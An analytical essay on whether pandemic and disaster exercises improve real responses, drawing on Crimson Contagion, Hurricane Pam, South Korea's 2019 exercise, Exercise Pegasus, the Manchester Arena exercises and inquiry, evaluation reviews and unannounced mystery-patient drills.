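The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a large pandemic exercise much closer to the event, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. It ended with four days in which federal agencies, 12 states, hospitals and companies acted out parts of a response. In the scenario, travellers carried a new influenza virus out of China, and doctors found the first American case in Chicago. The planners projected 586,000 American deaths.

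The department's draft report, dated October 2019, became public when the New York Times obtained it the following March. Participants had disagreed about which agency was in charge. States had not known how to request supplies, the available funds were too small, and American factories could not make enough protective equipment or medicines.

Many of these problems recurred within months. In March 2020 the government moved coordination of its response from the health department to FEMA, and states bid against one another for masks and ventilators. Reporters and politicians have often cited Crimson Contagion as a warning that officials ignored.

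The exercise's timing makes it weaker evidence than Cygnus. The first American COVID-19 case came about five months after the exercise and three months after the draft report, too soon for anyone to build a domestic mask industry. Officials had also been able to see the mask shortage for a decade without any exercise, because the national stockpile had released tens of millions of masks during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and had never replaced most of them.

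Crimson Contagion also did not cover the most damaging early failure, which was in testing. In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent state laboratories faulty test kits, and for several weeks the country could test very few people. The planners had chosen influenza, for which laboratories already have established methods. In their scenario, the World Health Organization declared a pandemic 47 days after the Chicago case, when it was too late to contain the virus. Participants therefore had little reason to consider what they would do in the first month without a working test.

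### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, 13 months before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, FEMA paid for an exercise in Baton Rouge about an imaginary hurricane called Pam. About 300 local, state and federal officials considered a slow Category 3 storm that pushed water over the levees and flooded the city. The planners assumed that little more than a third of residents would leave in time and that more than 60,000 people would die.

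Unlike in an ordinary tabletop exercise, participants in Pam wrote parts of a response plan as they talked. Boat crews, doctors and shelter managers worked on the sections they would have to use. The draft covered rescue and medical care in some detail but left many questions about transport open. A shortage of money delayed follow-up workshops, some until the summer of 2005.

The House of Representatives committee that investigated Katrina said Pam's lessons had not been fully implemented, but it also heard about improvements. Rescuers used the "lily pad" method from the Pam sessions. Boats and helicopters left people on the nearest high ground and went straight back for others, while a second group was supposed to take the survivors to safety. Health officials also opened temporary medical sites that they had planned during the exercise.

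More than a million people left the region before the storm, far more than the scenario had assumed. Some officials gave Pam part of the credit. But Hurricane Ivan had caused huge traffic jams in September 2004, which gave Louisiana a more direct reason to redesign its evacuation routes.

The lily pads worked only if vehicles came for the people on them. Thousands waited on motorway overpasses, at the Superdome stadium and at the convention centre, and buses did not reach the Superdome in large numbers until about three days after the storm. A state plan of April 2005 had made Louisiana's transportation department responsible for evacuation transport, but a Senate committee later found that the department had made no preparations. The first part of the rescue went well, but the onward transport failed, and the people left waiting benefited much less from the planning than they should have.

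Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, compared with 60,000 in the Pam scenario. Most of the difference probably reflects the scenario's pessimistic assumption about how many people would leave, so Pam shouldn't be credited with saving that many lives. Pam is still better evidence for the process defence of planning than any of the British exercises, because the people who had written the plan's rescue and medical sections used them even though the plan was an unfinished draft.

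### South Korea's December exercise

On 17 December 2019, about two dozen South Korean infectious disease experts held a tabletop exercise. In the scenario, a family returned from China with pneumonia of unknown cause and infected colleagues and medical staff. Reuters reported in March 2020 that a team at the national disease control agency had developed methods to identify and test for such a pathogen, with a new coronavirus in mind. The country's first COVID-19 patient arrived on 20 January, and the agency used these methods. Lee Sang-won, who helped lead the exercise, said they had been lucky in their choice of scenario but that the exercise had saved a lot of time.

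South Korean officials met test manufacturers on 27 January 2020, and regulators authorised the first commercial COVID-19 test kit eight days later. By the end of February, laboratories were carrying out more than 10,000 tests a day. The country reported fewer than 1,000 COVID-19 deaths that year, in a population of about 52 million.

| Exercise | Time before the event | In place when the event began | Missing or never rehearsed |
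|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, 2016 | Nearly four years | Some actions, in part | Work on quarantine, a plan for more testing |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Just over three years | At most 8 of 22 lessons, including a draft law | Health and social care capacity |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Five months | A draft report | Domestic supplies, a clear leader, a new test |
| Pam, 2004 | 13 months | Rescue methods, medical sites | Transport for people already rescued |
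| South Korea, 2019 | Five weeks | A method for testing | Little that is publicly known |

South Korea had the least time and apparently gained the most, perhaps partly because the experts produced something laboratory staff could use at once, without waiting for a minister to allocate actions or find money. But Lee's estimate of the benefit is one participant's opinion, and nobody knows whether the exercise saved two days or two weeks.

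The competing explanation is that South Korea was already prepared because of MERS. The 2015 outbreak infected 186 people there, killed 38 and caused a political crisis. Afterwards the country changed its rules so that regulators could quickly authorise new tests in an emergency. Hallett's report also describes extra isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could rapidly expand testing. The December exercise could not have produced any of this in five weeks.

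Taiwan's response supports the MERS explanation. Taiwan took no part in the South Korean exercise, but according to the evidence Hallett received, its experience of SARS enabled it to expand testing rapidly and to identify within days people who might have been exposed. Both places had built capacity after a serious coronavirus outbreak. Most likely, South Korea had the laboratories, companies and legal powers because of MERS, and the exercise gave its scientists a head start in using them. If British scientists had held the same exercise on the same day, they might have had a test just as early but still lacked the laboratories to run it at scale, which is roughly what happened in Britain without the exercise.

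This comparison weakens the case that exercises can replace experience. South Korean participants were preparing for the kind of outbreak they had experienced four years earlier. British participants in Alice had only heard about that outbreak, and they asked for a briefing paper but did not get one.

### Exercise Pegasus

Hallett recommended an exercise covering the whole United Kingdom at least every three years. Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, was the largest pandemic simulation in British history. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), its three main days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, dealt in turn with the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Every government department took part, along with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

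The organisers had fixed some of the faults of Cygnus. They chose a disease other than influenza and started the scenario early enough for participants to try to contain it. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2026), a minister said each phase had involved 6,000 professionals, more than six times as many people as took part in Cygnus. The focus groups included voluntary organisations and businesses.

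In the same debate, Baroness Finn objected that the exercise's main days were weeks apart, whereas a real pandemic exhausts people because it never stops. The minister replied that the exercise was partly meant to make sure people knew one another and processes were in place. That aim is sensible, but an exercise with three-week breaks between phases can't test whether a team would still make good decisions in its second month. Lord Scriven said local emergency partnerships now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained, a problem closer to what happened after Cygnus.

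These partnerships had already reported difficulties in Exercise Solaris, a tabletop exercise held to prepare for Pegasus. The MJ's *pandemic pandemonium* describes feedback from 17 of them, including "widespread and repeated uncertainty" about who would make decisions.

The UK government published its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* on 25 March 2026, replacing the influenza strategy of 2011. According to its web page, the strategy draws on early findings from Pegasus and contains actions for England to complete by 2030. Some lessons therefore reached policy within five months of the live exercise, much faster than anything that followed Cygnus.

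The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* recommends that governments publish a report within three months of the end of any civil emergency exercise, and an action plan naming who will do what within six months. Live participation in Exercise Pegasus ended on 5 November 2025, so those deadlines would have fallen on 5 February and 5 May 2026. In January 2026 the minister promised the report "this winter" without making clear which winter, and the strategy page gives the date as winter 2026.

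Officials could argue that the exercise ends only with its fourth phase, on recovery, planned for summer 2026. Even if that phase finished on 31 August, the report would be due by the end of November, so publishing it in December or later would still miss the deadline. Waiting for the last phase also means that organisations that had problems in September 2025 might wait more than a year for a full public account of them. The minister's promise to run one major exercise a year and publish findings annually is useful, but looser than Hallett's three-month deadline.

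It is now easier to notice if the work stops again. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard, last updated in November 2026, that tracks the implementation of the Inquiry's recommendations. A similar public table for Cygnus would have shown in 2018 that most of the work was behind schedule. However, a dashboard can only show whether somebody has marked an action complete, and an action such as "publish a strategy" is complete once the document is published.

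The habit of producing documents seems to have continued after the pandemic. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), published in November, found dozens of committees, strategies, action plans and frameworks with "resilience" in the title, most of them unconnected. The committee judged that the country was underprepared and lacked systems linking overall strategy to operational capacity.

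### Which exercises people hear about

Nearly everything known about Cygnus, Alice and Pam comes from investigations that followed a failure. For one report, Hallett's team examined more than 18,000 relevant documents and obtained over 200 witness statements. Investigators studied the Manchester Arena attack because people had died, and the Exxon Valdez spill because oil had covered a coast. Governments rarely appoint a judge to find out why an outbreak stayed small, and the best-known account of the South Korean exercise is a news story.

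Relying on inquiries can badly distort estimates of how often organisations act on what they learn from exercises. Suppose 100 organisations rehearse an emergency and later face it. Sixty of them act on the exercise's findings and 40 do not. Inquiries then examine 90% of the failed responses and 10% of the successful ones.

| | Organisations | Failed responses | Failures investigated | Successes investigated |
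|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on the findings | 60 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Did not act | 40 | 20 | 18 | 2 |

Thirty of the 100 responses failed, including 27 of the 34 that were investigated. Someone who read only the inquiry reports would therefore think that rehearsed organisations fail about 80% of the time. Across all 100 responses, one in six of the organisations that acted on their rehearsals' findings failed, compared with half of those that did nothing. Acting on the findings would look nearly useless to a reader of the inquiry reports, because nine of the 14 investigated organisations that did so failed.

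Hindsight adds to the problem because an exercise can produce 22 lessons, and investigators naturally concentrate on the ones that a later disaster confirmed. Lessons about events that never happened go unexamined, so nobody knows whether ignoring them was negligent or a sensible use of limited money. Britain's officials had to choose among many risks. Lists of cases also omit emergencies that good preparation prevented altogether.

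A fair sample would start with the exercises and track what happened afterward. Researchers could list every national pandemic exercise held in, say, 40 countries between 2010 and 2019, including those with unpublished reports. For each finding, assessors who did not know how the country later fared would record whether the government had put the necessary people, equipment, authority and money in place by the end of 2019. A second team would measure specific parts of the response in early 2020, such as the number of days between the first case and the ten-thousandth test.

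The sample would also need countries that had held no exercise, and researchers would have to compare countries with similar wealth and experience of outbreaks. Otherwise they might credit an exercise with what South Korea learned from MERS. Even then, governments that act on exercise findings are probably better run in other ways, a problem that also affects the comparisons of preparedness scores. Random assignment could deal with that problem at a local level. After a national exercise, a government could choose half of its local emergency partnerships by lot, give them money and a deadline to fix the problems they had found, and test all the partnerships a year later.

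The first obstacle to such a study is the lack of a complete list of exercises. Hallett recommended a single archive for exercise reports, action plans and emergency plans from across the United Kingdom. If governments keep it properly, it will include exercises for emergencies that never came and for emergencies that were handled well.

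## What tabletop and live exercises change

Trainers often judge their courses by a four-level scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick, an American researcher, published in 1959. The levels are reaction (what participants thought of the training), learning (what they know or can do at the end), behaviour (what they later do differently at work) and results (what changes for the organisation or the people it serves).

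Suppose the hospital holds an exercise about the patient with an unfamiliar infection. A feedback form records the triage nurse's reaction, and a quiz tests her learning. Measuring her behaviour would require checking months later whether she asks feverish patients about travel. The result that matters is how many people in the waiting room catch the infection. The nurse could enjoy the exercise, pass the quiz and still send the next such patient to sit among the others.

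### Mostly feedback forms and quizzes

*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of exercises on treating, sorting and transporting casualties before they reach hospital. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* (de Rooij, Belfroid and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 62 evaluations of courses and exercises for public health staff. The table shows how many studies measured each kind of outcome.

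| Outcome | Tabletop exercises for mass casualties (13 studies) | Courses and exercises on infectious disease (62 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 10 | 45 |
| Learning | 10 | 45 |
| Behaviour | 2 | 9 |
| Results | 3 | 4 |

Even the small numbers in the last two rows overstate the evidence. de Rooij and colleagues counted self-reported changes as behaviour. In the 2026 review, one of the two behaviour studies followed a Swedish course in disaster medicine and cited as evidence that participants had taken on jobs such as preparedness coordinator. The review also counted this study under results because the organisers had run more courses, held refresher meetings and kept revising contingency plans. Another of the three results studies used a two-year follow-up to develop measures of hospital preparedness. Only one of the 13 studies, on the Manchester Arena bombing, looked at a real emergency.

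Prashanth and colleagues added a category between learning and behaviour for performance that observers scored during an exercise, and found eight studies that measured it. Watching a nurse sort casualties is a better test than a quiz, but it still measures what she does in an exercise rather than in a real emergency.

Larger and broader reviews have found much the same. *Tabletop Simulations in Medical Emergencies* (Frégeau, Vinette and colleagues, 2025) covered 70 studies, of which 33 were descriptive. Most outcomes concerned participants' reactions or learning. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies with lessons about running exercises well. Ten evaluated a single exercise, and many of the lessons came from the people who had designed the exercises. Only six of the 15 studies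 reported their methods fully enough to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

An organisation that cites participants' satisfaction, or their improved test scores, has not yet shown that it would respond any better to a disaster. Disasters are rare, so few researchers get the chance to measure behaviour in one, and the resulting gap in the evidence doesn't mean that exercises fail.

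### The one randomised trial

One of the 13 studies in the 2026 review was a randomised trial, *A comparison of SIEVE, SORT, and START triage training effectiveness* (Chumvanichaya, Yuksen and colleagues, 2025). In it, 83 paramedic students in Bangkok learned three procedures for deciding which casualties to treat first. Every student heard a 20-minute lecture. Then 41 did a 40-minute tabletop exercise in groups of four, while the other 42 practised alone in virtual reality for 30 minutes after a short introduction to the equipment.

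Scores on a 20-question test rose from about 12.5 to 16.0 in the tabletop group and from 12.2 to 16.4 in the virtual reality group. A week later, each student assessed ten actors playing casualties, and two specialists scored whether the student had followed the steps, kept them in order and reached the right decision. The groups did about equally well on the simplest procedure. On SORT, which requires measurements such as blood pressure and level of consciousness, the virtual reality group averaged 14.4 points and the tabletop group 12.1. The virtual reality group also scored higher on START, though that difference could have been due to chance.

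The trial compared two ways of practising, and every student received training, so it can't show that tabletop exercises work. The lecture alone might have produced the whole gain on the written test, and students also answered the same questions both times, in a different order. The examiners knew which way each student had practised.

In its most useful result, the two groups' written scores were nearly equal, but their practical scores on the hardest procedure differed by almost a fifth. A trainer who had used only the quiz would have called the two methods equivalent. One plausible reason is that students in virtual reality had practised examining patients, while students at the table had talked about it.

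More realistic practice may not always be better. The guideline review *Management of mass casualty incidents* describes a 2010 trial in which seven trainees practised in virtual reality and eight in a live drill. The two groups' average ratings for sorting casualties were almost identical, at 3.55 and 3.47 out of 5. With only 15 people, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

### Two exercises and a bombing

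In March 2017, health services in Greater Manchester were planning how to share out casualties among hospitals after a major attack. Each hospital would agree in advance how many seriously injured patients it could take in the first two hours, so ambulance controllers would not have to ring round for beds.

On 22 March, 108 people, mostly senior and middle-ranking commanders in the health service, talked through the plan in a tabletop exercise, Exercise Elsa. The scenario had about 400 casualties from two simultaneous incidents. A week later, Exercise Socrates simulated a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester Airport with 187 casualties. It used the Emergo Train System, in which staff treat and move symbols that represent patients. Ambulance staff sent the simulated patients to hospitals according to the plan, and hospital staff decided in real time how to treat them.

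On 22 May, 54 days after the Socrates exercise, a suicide bomber killed 22 people as a concert ended at the Manchester Arena. Another 116 needed hospital treatment. That night, managers decided to use the new plan, although it was still in development.

Skryabina and colleagues later surveyed health staff who had responded to attacks in Britain that year. They received 86 replies, 79 of them about Manchester, and interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders. Thirty-six of the 86 survey respondents had taken part in a recent exercise.

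Interviewees described specific changes that the exercises had led to. Staff who supplied blood for transfusions had found problems during an exercise and fixed them before the attack. A clinician who had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries described choosing patients for surgery differently that night. Another hospital moved patients along a one-way route it had tried in the exercise. One interviewee said managers would not have dared to use the new plan if the Socrates exercise had not given them confidence in it.

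These accounts are the best evidence in the study because they are more specific than general statements that the exercises helped, and so can be checked. For example, someone could find out whether the blood service changed its procedure in April, or whether patients reached the hospitals named in the plan. If several of these accounts are right, the exercises built capacity to respond in under two months.

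### "Strong objective evidence"

The study by Skryabina and colleagues suggests that the exercises improved the response. They concluded that it provides "strong objective evidence" of this, but the evidence is not objective in the usual sense, because all of it came from what staff remembered and believed three to seven months later. They did not analyse patients' records, waiting times or survival.

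The survey compared the two groups on 18 measures, and only one showed a clear difference.

| Average rating | Took part in an exercise | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| How well training had prepared them personally | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Their own performance in the response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Their organisation's communication with outsiders | 3.42 | 3.64 |

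The difference in how prepared people felt is probably not due to chance, since it would remain significant after a strict correction for 18 tests. But people who had just done an exercise would likely rate their training more highly whether or not it had improved their work. They rated their own performance about the same as other people rated theirs.

The survey can't show that the exercises were useless either. Almost half of the comparison group had practised their emergency plan in the previous three years, so the survey compared recent practice with less or older practice. Interviewees also said that colleagues who had missed the exercises benefited from working beside those who had attended. That help would make the two groups look alike even if the exercises had improved the whole response.

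Staff volunteered to take part, which is another source of bias, since those who thought the exercises were worthwhile may have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them. Only 13 of the 108 people who attended Elsa replied, although some of the others may not have worked on the response. The first author conducted most of the interviews, and in one published exchange the interviewer suggested that the changes had saved lives before the interviewee agreed. Three of the five authors worked in Public Health England's emergency response department at the time of the exercises, though not in the teams that delivered them.

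Of the 28 people who attended Socrates, 24 said it had improved their ability to respond, compared with five of the 13 who attended Elsa, the tabletop exercise. Practising the work may have been more useful than discussing it. However, Elsa was mostly for commanders and 70% of the survey's respondents had operational roles, so the exercises may have suited different people.

The 2026 review counts the Manchester study as a tabletop study and lists only the Socrates scenario, but Skryabina and colleagues classify Socrates as operations-based. The boundary between the two types is blurred, since *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* treats ETS as a cheaper, tabletop-style alternative to live drills and finds that it offers many of the same learning benefits. Still, a manager planning a two-hour discussion in a meeting room shouldn't expect the results that Socrates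 participants reported.

### What happened at the Arena

A public inquiry led by Sir John Saunders, a retired judge, was much more critical of the response outside the hospitals. Saunders found it "far below the standard it should have been" (Jacques, 2022, *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*). The emergency services did not agree on a place to meet or use a shared radio channel. In *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*, Russel called the fire service's response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective". According to IFSEC Global, the inquiry found that one of the people who died, and possibly a second, might have lived if the response had been better.

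Many of these failures had occurred a year earlier in Winchester Accord, a live exercise at the Trafford Centre, a shopping centre near Manchester. Police, firefighters and paramedics had rehearsed their response to an attack by gunmen and suicide bombers.

| | Winchester Accord, May 2016 | Manchester Arena, May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer in initial command | Overwhelmed, especially early on | Struggling 26 minutes after the explosion, and hard to reach by phone |
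| Firefighters | Absent for over two hours, because police did not call them forward | Absent for about two hours, unable to get through to police |
| Paramedics | Absent for over two hours | One at the scene of the explosion in the first 40 minutes |

The force duty officer, who was in initial command, told the Manchester Arena inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed. He said he had deliberately withheld information from the other services because he feared they would keep their staff out if he shared it. Saunders, who chaired the inquiry, ruled that the officer had too much to do. These details come from Sky News' *Manchester Arena inquiry*, IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response* and Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*.

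Winchester Accord was one of several warnings. The Independent reports that Exercise Sherman, in July 2016, simulated an attack in the foyer where the bomb later exploded. *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021) reports that the police inspectorate told the force six months before the attack that it relied too heavily on the force duty officer. The inquiry concluded that by 2017 the force was well aware of this problem and had not done enough about it (Police Professional, *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing*).

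The inquiry and the survey do not contradict each other. The survey covered only health staff, so no police officers or firefighters took part. Of the 86 respondents, 64 worked for hospital trusts and five for the ambulance service. Hospitals could receive patients well while injured people at the Arena waited too long for help. Respondents also rated their organisations' communication with outsiders well below command and coordination, which hints at the problem.

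Hospitals acted on their exercise within weeks, while the police had not acted on theirs after a year, most likely because different people had to make the changes. The blood service could alter its own procedure without asking anyone. Senior police had to decide to relieve the force duty officer, and several services had to agree on a shared radio channel. The inquiry also found that some agencies had no system for making sure staff learned from exercises, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals.

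Winchester Accord worked very well as a test. It showed almost exactly what would go wrong, which few documents in this field have done. But although the force duty officer became overwhelmed during the exercise in May 2016, the officer on duty in May 2017 had no more help.

### How an exercise can mislead

Winchester Accord at least revealed problems to its participants. Other exercises hide them, probably most often because the people who wrote the plan also write the scenario. If a hospital's plan provides one isolation room, its planners will naturally imagine one infectious patient, who arrives when the room is free. The exercise then shows only that the plan suits the emergency it was written for. Chambers and colleagues cite researchers who had run 31 tabletop exercises and advised building scenarios around problems from earlier exercises, such as confusion over who is in charge.

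Facilitators can also hide how long a team would have hesitated alone. In six of the seven exercises that Prashanth and colleagues class as decision training for teams, facilitators supplied information at set times, asked clarifying questions and gave prompts when decisions slowed down. This is good teaching, but organisers who want to assess performance should interfere less. However, Chambers and colleagues found that most of the exercises they reviewed tried to serve several purposes at once.

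In a tabletop exercise, saying what you would do usually counts as doing it. A fire commander can say "I would ring the police", and the discussion moves on. In Manchester, firefighters actually tried to reach the police and couldn't. Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'* describes evidence that the fire and ambulance services were waiting for a call from the police during the Winchester Accord exercise. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator would probably have told them that the call had come.

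Some of the people whose decisions matter most don't attend exercises. For *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises*, Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 Iranian health managers who had run exercises. Several said senior managers stayed away or treated exercises as a formality, and one admitted attending only to appear on the list of participants. When the person who can close a waiting room is missing, somebody else has to guess what they would decide. Chambers and colleagues found that such gaps led participants to make wrong assumptions about other people's roles and abilities.

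One of the Iranian managers said that a good exercise would identify weaknesses, but the organisers would run the same exercise the next year without taking them into account. Others described exercises that ended without a plan for corrections, and experienced managers who left before passing on what they knew. These interviews can't show how common the problems are, and political appointments may make turnover worse in Iran than elsewhere. But British officials, working under a very different system of government, also failed to make anyone responsible for the actions from Exercise Alice.

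A finding that nobody is assigned to fix may be worse than no finding, because the organisation can still record that it has tested its plan. A hospital that learns from an exercise that its on-call doctor can't be reached at night, and changes nothing, has used a day of staff time and is no readier, but its records now list an exercise and a report. This would be substitution if the report led the board to believe that someone was fixing the problem. No study in these reviews tested for that effect.

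### Fading skills and unfinished repairs

The reviews contain almost no evidence on how quickly people forget what they practised. Of the 13 studies of tabletop exercises, only the Bangkok trial tested participants after a delay, which was one week. Even that trial can't show whether students forgot anything during the week, because they took the written test only on the day of training and the practical test only a week later.

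Interviewees in Manchester said repeatedly that their recent practice had helped. One person who had set up a control room panicked for the first couple of minutes, then found a card listing the necessary actions and followed it. This person did not know whether the same would have happened six months after the exercise. A study of an American school bus scenario recommends exercising every six months, and research on memory generally supports spacing practice out, but neither establishes the right interval for a hospital.

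The Manchester exercises were therefore close to a best case. If a hospital holds a major live exercise only every three years, the English minimum, and an attack is equally likely on any day, there is about a 5% chance that the attack comes within 54 days after an exercise. On average, it would come a year and a half after the last one.

An organisation can also lose skills through staff turnover, even if nobody forgets anything. If a third of a hospital's staff take part in a live exercise and a fifth of all staff leave each year, only about 17% of the staff three years later will have taken part (0.33 × 0.8³), unless new recruits have done something similar elsewhere. A team of six would then include, on average, one person who had taken part. Skryabina and colleagues noted that the Manchester response relied too much on experienced staff who had recently done an exercise.

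Written procedures and equipment last longer than memories, so it matters whether organisations fix the problems an exercise reveals. None of these reviews reports how often they do overall. Most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus were left unfinished, but that is only one case, and it became famous because of what followed. The closest general figure comes from courses that teach people to train others, where de Rooij and colleagues found that between 20% and 44% of participants had developed new training within six months. Running a course is much easier than adding laboratory capacity or reorganising a police command, so the rate for harder fixes is probably lower.

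Exercises may at least help people notice what needs fixing. In the Manchester survey, 86% of those who had taken part in an exercise said that the response had revealed limitations in their plans, compared with 64% of the others. They were also more likely to say they understood how those limitations would be addressed (89% versus 62%). Staff who attend exercises may already be more involved in planning, which could explain both differences. Understanding how a limitation will be addressed also doesn't mean that it has been fixed.

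To find out whether a repair works, an organisation has to retest it in a way that would expose the original fault. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *GMFRS improvements since 2017* lists Exercise Socrates 2, a tabletop exercise held in September 2018 partly to ensure that the lessons of the Arena attack had been learned. Socrates 2 was another discussion, but in 2021 the service also held an unannounced mobilisation, which could test whether crews would set off.

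## Unannounced drills and timed responses to real outbreaks

New York City's health department tests hospitals with mystery patients, actors feigning suspicious symptoms. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes 95 such visits between December 2015 and May 2016.

The department invited 50 hospitals with emergency departments, and 49 agreed. In 53 drills, an actor posed as a patient with a fever and a painted-on rash after a trip to Europe, which suggested measles. In the other 42, the actor posed as a patient with a fever, breathing trouble and a recent trip to the Middle East, which suggested MERS. At most two employees at each hospital knew about the visit, and an evaluator who arrived separately timed the response. A hospital passed if staff gave the patient a mask and isolated them, and failed if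 nobody had assessed the patient within 30 minutes.

Hospitals passed 78% of the drills. After a patient arrived, staff took a median of 1.5 minutes to provide a mask and 8.5 minutes to isolate the patient, but the slowest cases took 47 and 57 minutes, respectively. Only 36% of staff cleaned their hands.

Nineteen of the 49 hospitals (39%) failed at least one drill, about the share expected if all the hospitals were equally likely to pass. Hospitals averaged about two drills each, and if each had a 78% chance of passing any one drill, about 39% would fail at least one of two (1 − 0.78²). The drills may therefore not have identified a weak group of hospitals, and failures may have depended more on who was on duty than on which hospital it was. Two drills per hospital are too few to be sure, and the evaluators did not record how busy or short-staffed each department was.

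Staff masked and isolated the patient in 71 of the 81 drills in which they asked about travel (88%), but in only three of the 14 in which they didn't (21%). The staff who asked may simply have been more alert and would have done better anyway. Foote and colleagues still suggested that routinely asking about travel could prevent exposures, which was sensible advice when hospitals were worried about diseases brought in by air travelers.

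### A dead duck in Central Park

Kyaw, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness*, describe 73 drills held ten years later, between January and June 2026, in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. The actors, all in their twenties, played patients with a cough, a fever and one pink eye. In their story, they had not traveled, but they had tried to rescue a sick duck in Central Park without wearing gloves, and the duck had died. They replied "Does a sick bird count?" if staff asked whether they had been near anyone ill.

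Staff asked about symptoms in 93% of the drills and about travel in 80%. At triage they asked about sick or dead animals in only seven of the 73 (10%). They masked the patient in 82% of drills, isolated the patient in 71%, and did both in 60%.

| | Emergency departments, 2015–16 (95 drills) | Emergency departments, 2026 (42) | Hospital outpatient clinics, 2026 (19) | Urgent care centres, 2026 (12) |
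|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about travel | 85% | 83% | 74% | 75% |
| Masked the patient | 88% | 86% | 84% | 67% |
| Isolated the patient | 80% | 57% | 84% | 100% |
| Did both | 78% | 55% | 68% | 67% |
| Median minutes to isolation | 8.5 | 9.5 | 20 | 9 |

In 2026 hospitals were still asking patients about travel, a habit they had learned from diseases such as Ebola and MERS. Patients could now truthfully answer "no", which a nurse could easily take as reassurance. Staff followed the screening procedure fairly reliably, so an inspector who checked only for that would have given most of these facilities a good mark, even though the procedure suited an earlier threat and could not detect the current disease.

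Kyaw and colleagues did not report whether patients whom staff had asked about travel fared better or worse than the others, so the drills can't show that the question misled anyone. But the pattern in the emergency departments fits that explanation. Staff there masked patients about as often as in 2015–16 but isolated them much less often. A cough and a fever are enough to justify a mask, while isolation requires someone to suspect an unusual disease.

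Space may also have mattered. After triage, 20 of the 42 emergency department patients went to a curtained cubicle or a hallway. All 12 urgent care patients went to a private room, quite possibly because every patient there does. An urgent care centre could therefore isolate a patient without anyone noticing a danger, and the clinician wore full protective equipment for only one of the 12.

Across all facilities, clinicians wore gloves, a mask, a gown and eye protection in 17 of 68 encounters (25%). Most wore gloves and a mask, but fewer than a third wore eye protection. The actors had instructions to mention the duck even if nobody asked. Staff still failed to identify the patient as at risk of bird flu in 26 of 71 drills, and planned to notify the health department in only about half.

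The drill results aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that New York's emergency departments got worse over the decade. The 2026 scenario was harder, and some drills took place in winter, when a patient with a fever and cough doesn't stand out because of seasonal flu. The later drills also covered a wider area. The figures for protective equipment measure different things, because the 74% that Foote and colleagues reported covered only drills in which staff had isolated the patient.

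Selection differed too. Nearly every hospital invited in 2015 took part, but nobody knows how many facilities declined the later invitation. Facilities that volunteer for a surprise test are probably more confident than average, and in 2026 their coordinators received a one-page handout on bird flu beforehand. Some staff may have realised they were being tested. These factors would make the results look better than ordinary readiness. The results could also understate readiness, because an actor can't fake a temperature and a clinician who saw a normal reading had some reason to be less concerned.

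### Repeating the drill

Unannounced drills can train participants as well as test them. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) describes 50 drills at 41 community clinics in New York in 2015 and 2016. About 95% of the participants who gave feedback said the drill had made them better prepared.

Thirteen clinic networks went through the drill more than once. Participants were satisfied, but the networks' speed and quality did not improve significantly. This is weak evidence that repeating a drill doesn't help, because the organisers deliberately chose different clinics within each network for later rounds. Those rounds mostly tested whether lessons had spread from one clinic to others in its network. The organisers had also planned for enough networks to detect an improvement of five minutes per round, but the median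 time to screen a patient in these networks' first drills was only five minutes.

Across all the clinics, the share of patients who got a mask from the first person they met rose from 47% in the first round to 75% in the third. The mix of clinics and scenarios also changed, so the drills may not have caused the improvement.

These clinics had an easier test than the hospitals. They signed up first come, first served, most received $1,000 for emergency supplies, and each chose its own scenario in advance. Even so, staff masked only 59% of the patients with a measles-like rash, compared with 93% of those with flu symptoms. Measles spreads through the air, but a rash does not make people think of masks the way a cough does.

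### Do better procedures go with better drills?

Spanish researchers sent actors feigning symptoms of bird flu to hospitals and public health centres in late 2007 to check whether staff followed the preparedness plans. *Usefulness of simulated cases for assessing pandemic influenza preparedness plans* (Cardeñosa, Domínguez and colleagues, 2010) reports that 89% of the centres did not respond correctly. Ali and Williams write that in eight visits to primary care clinics, no clinic gave the actor a mask or reported the case.

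Evidence from Israel is much more favorable to written procedures. *Relationship Between Standards of Procedures for Pandemic Flu and Level of Hospital Performance* (2008) compared grades for the pandemic flu procedures of every Israeli general hospital with the hospitals' scores in a bird flu drill. Hospitals with better procedures scored moderately higher. The sections that mattered most covered work that staff found unfamiliar or dangerous, such as protecting themselves. Lee Clarke's theory suggests the opposite, that documents help least where experience is lacking.

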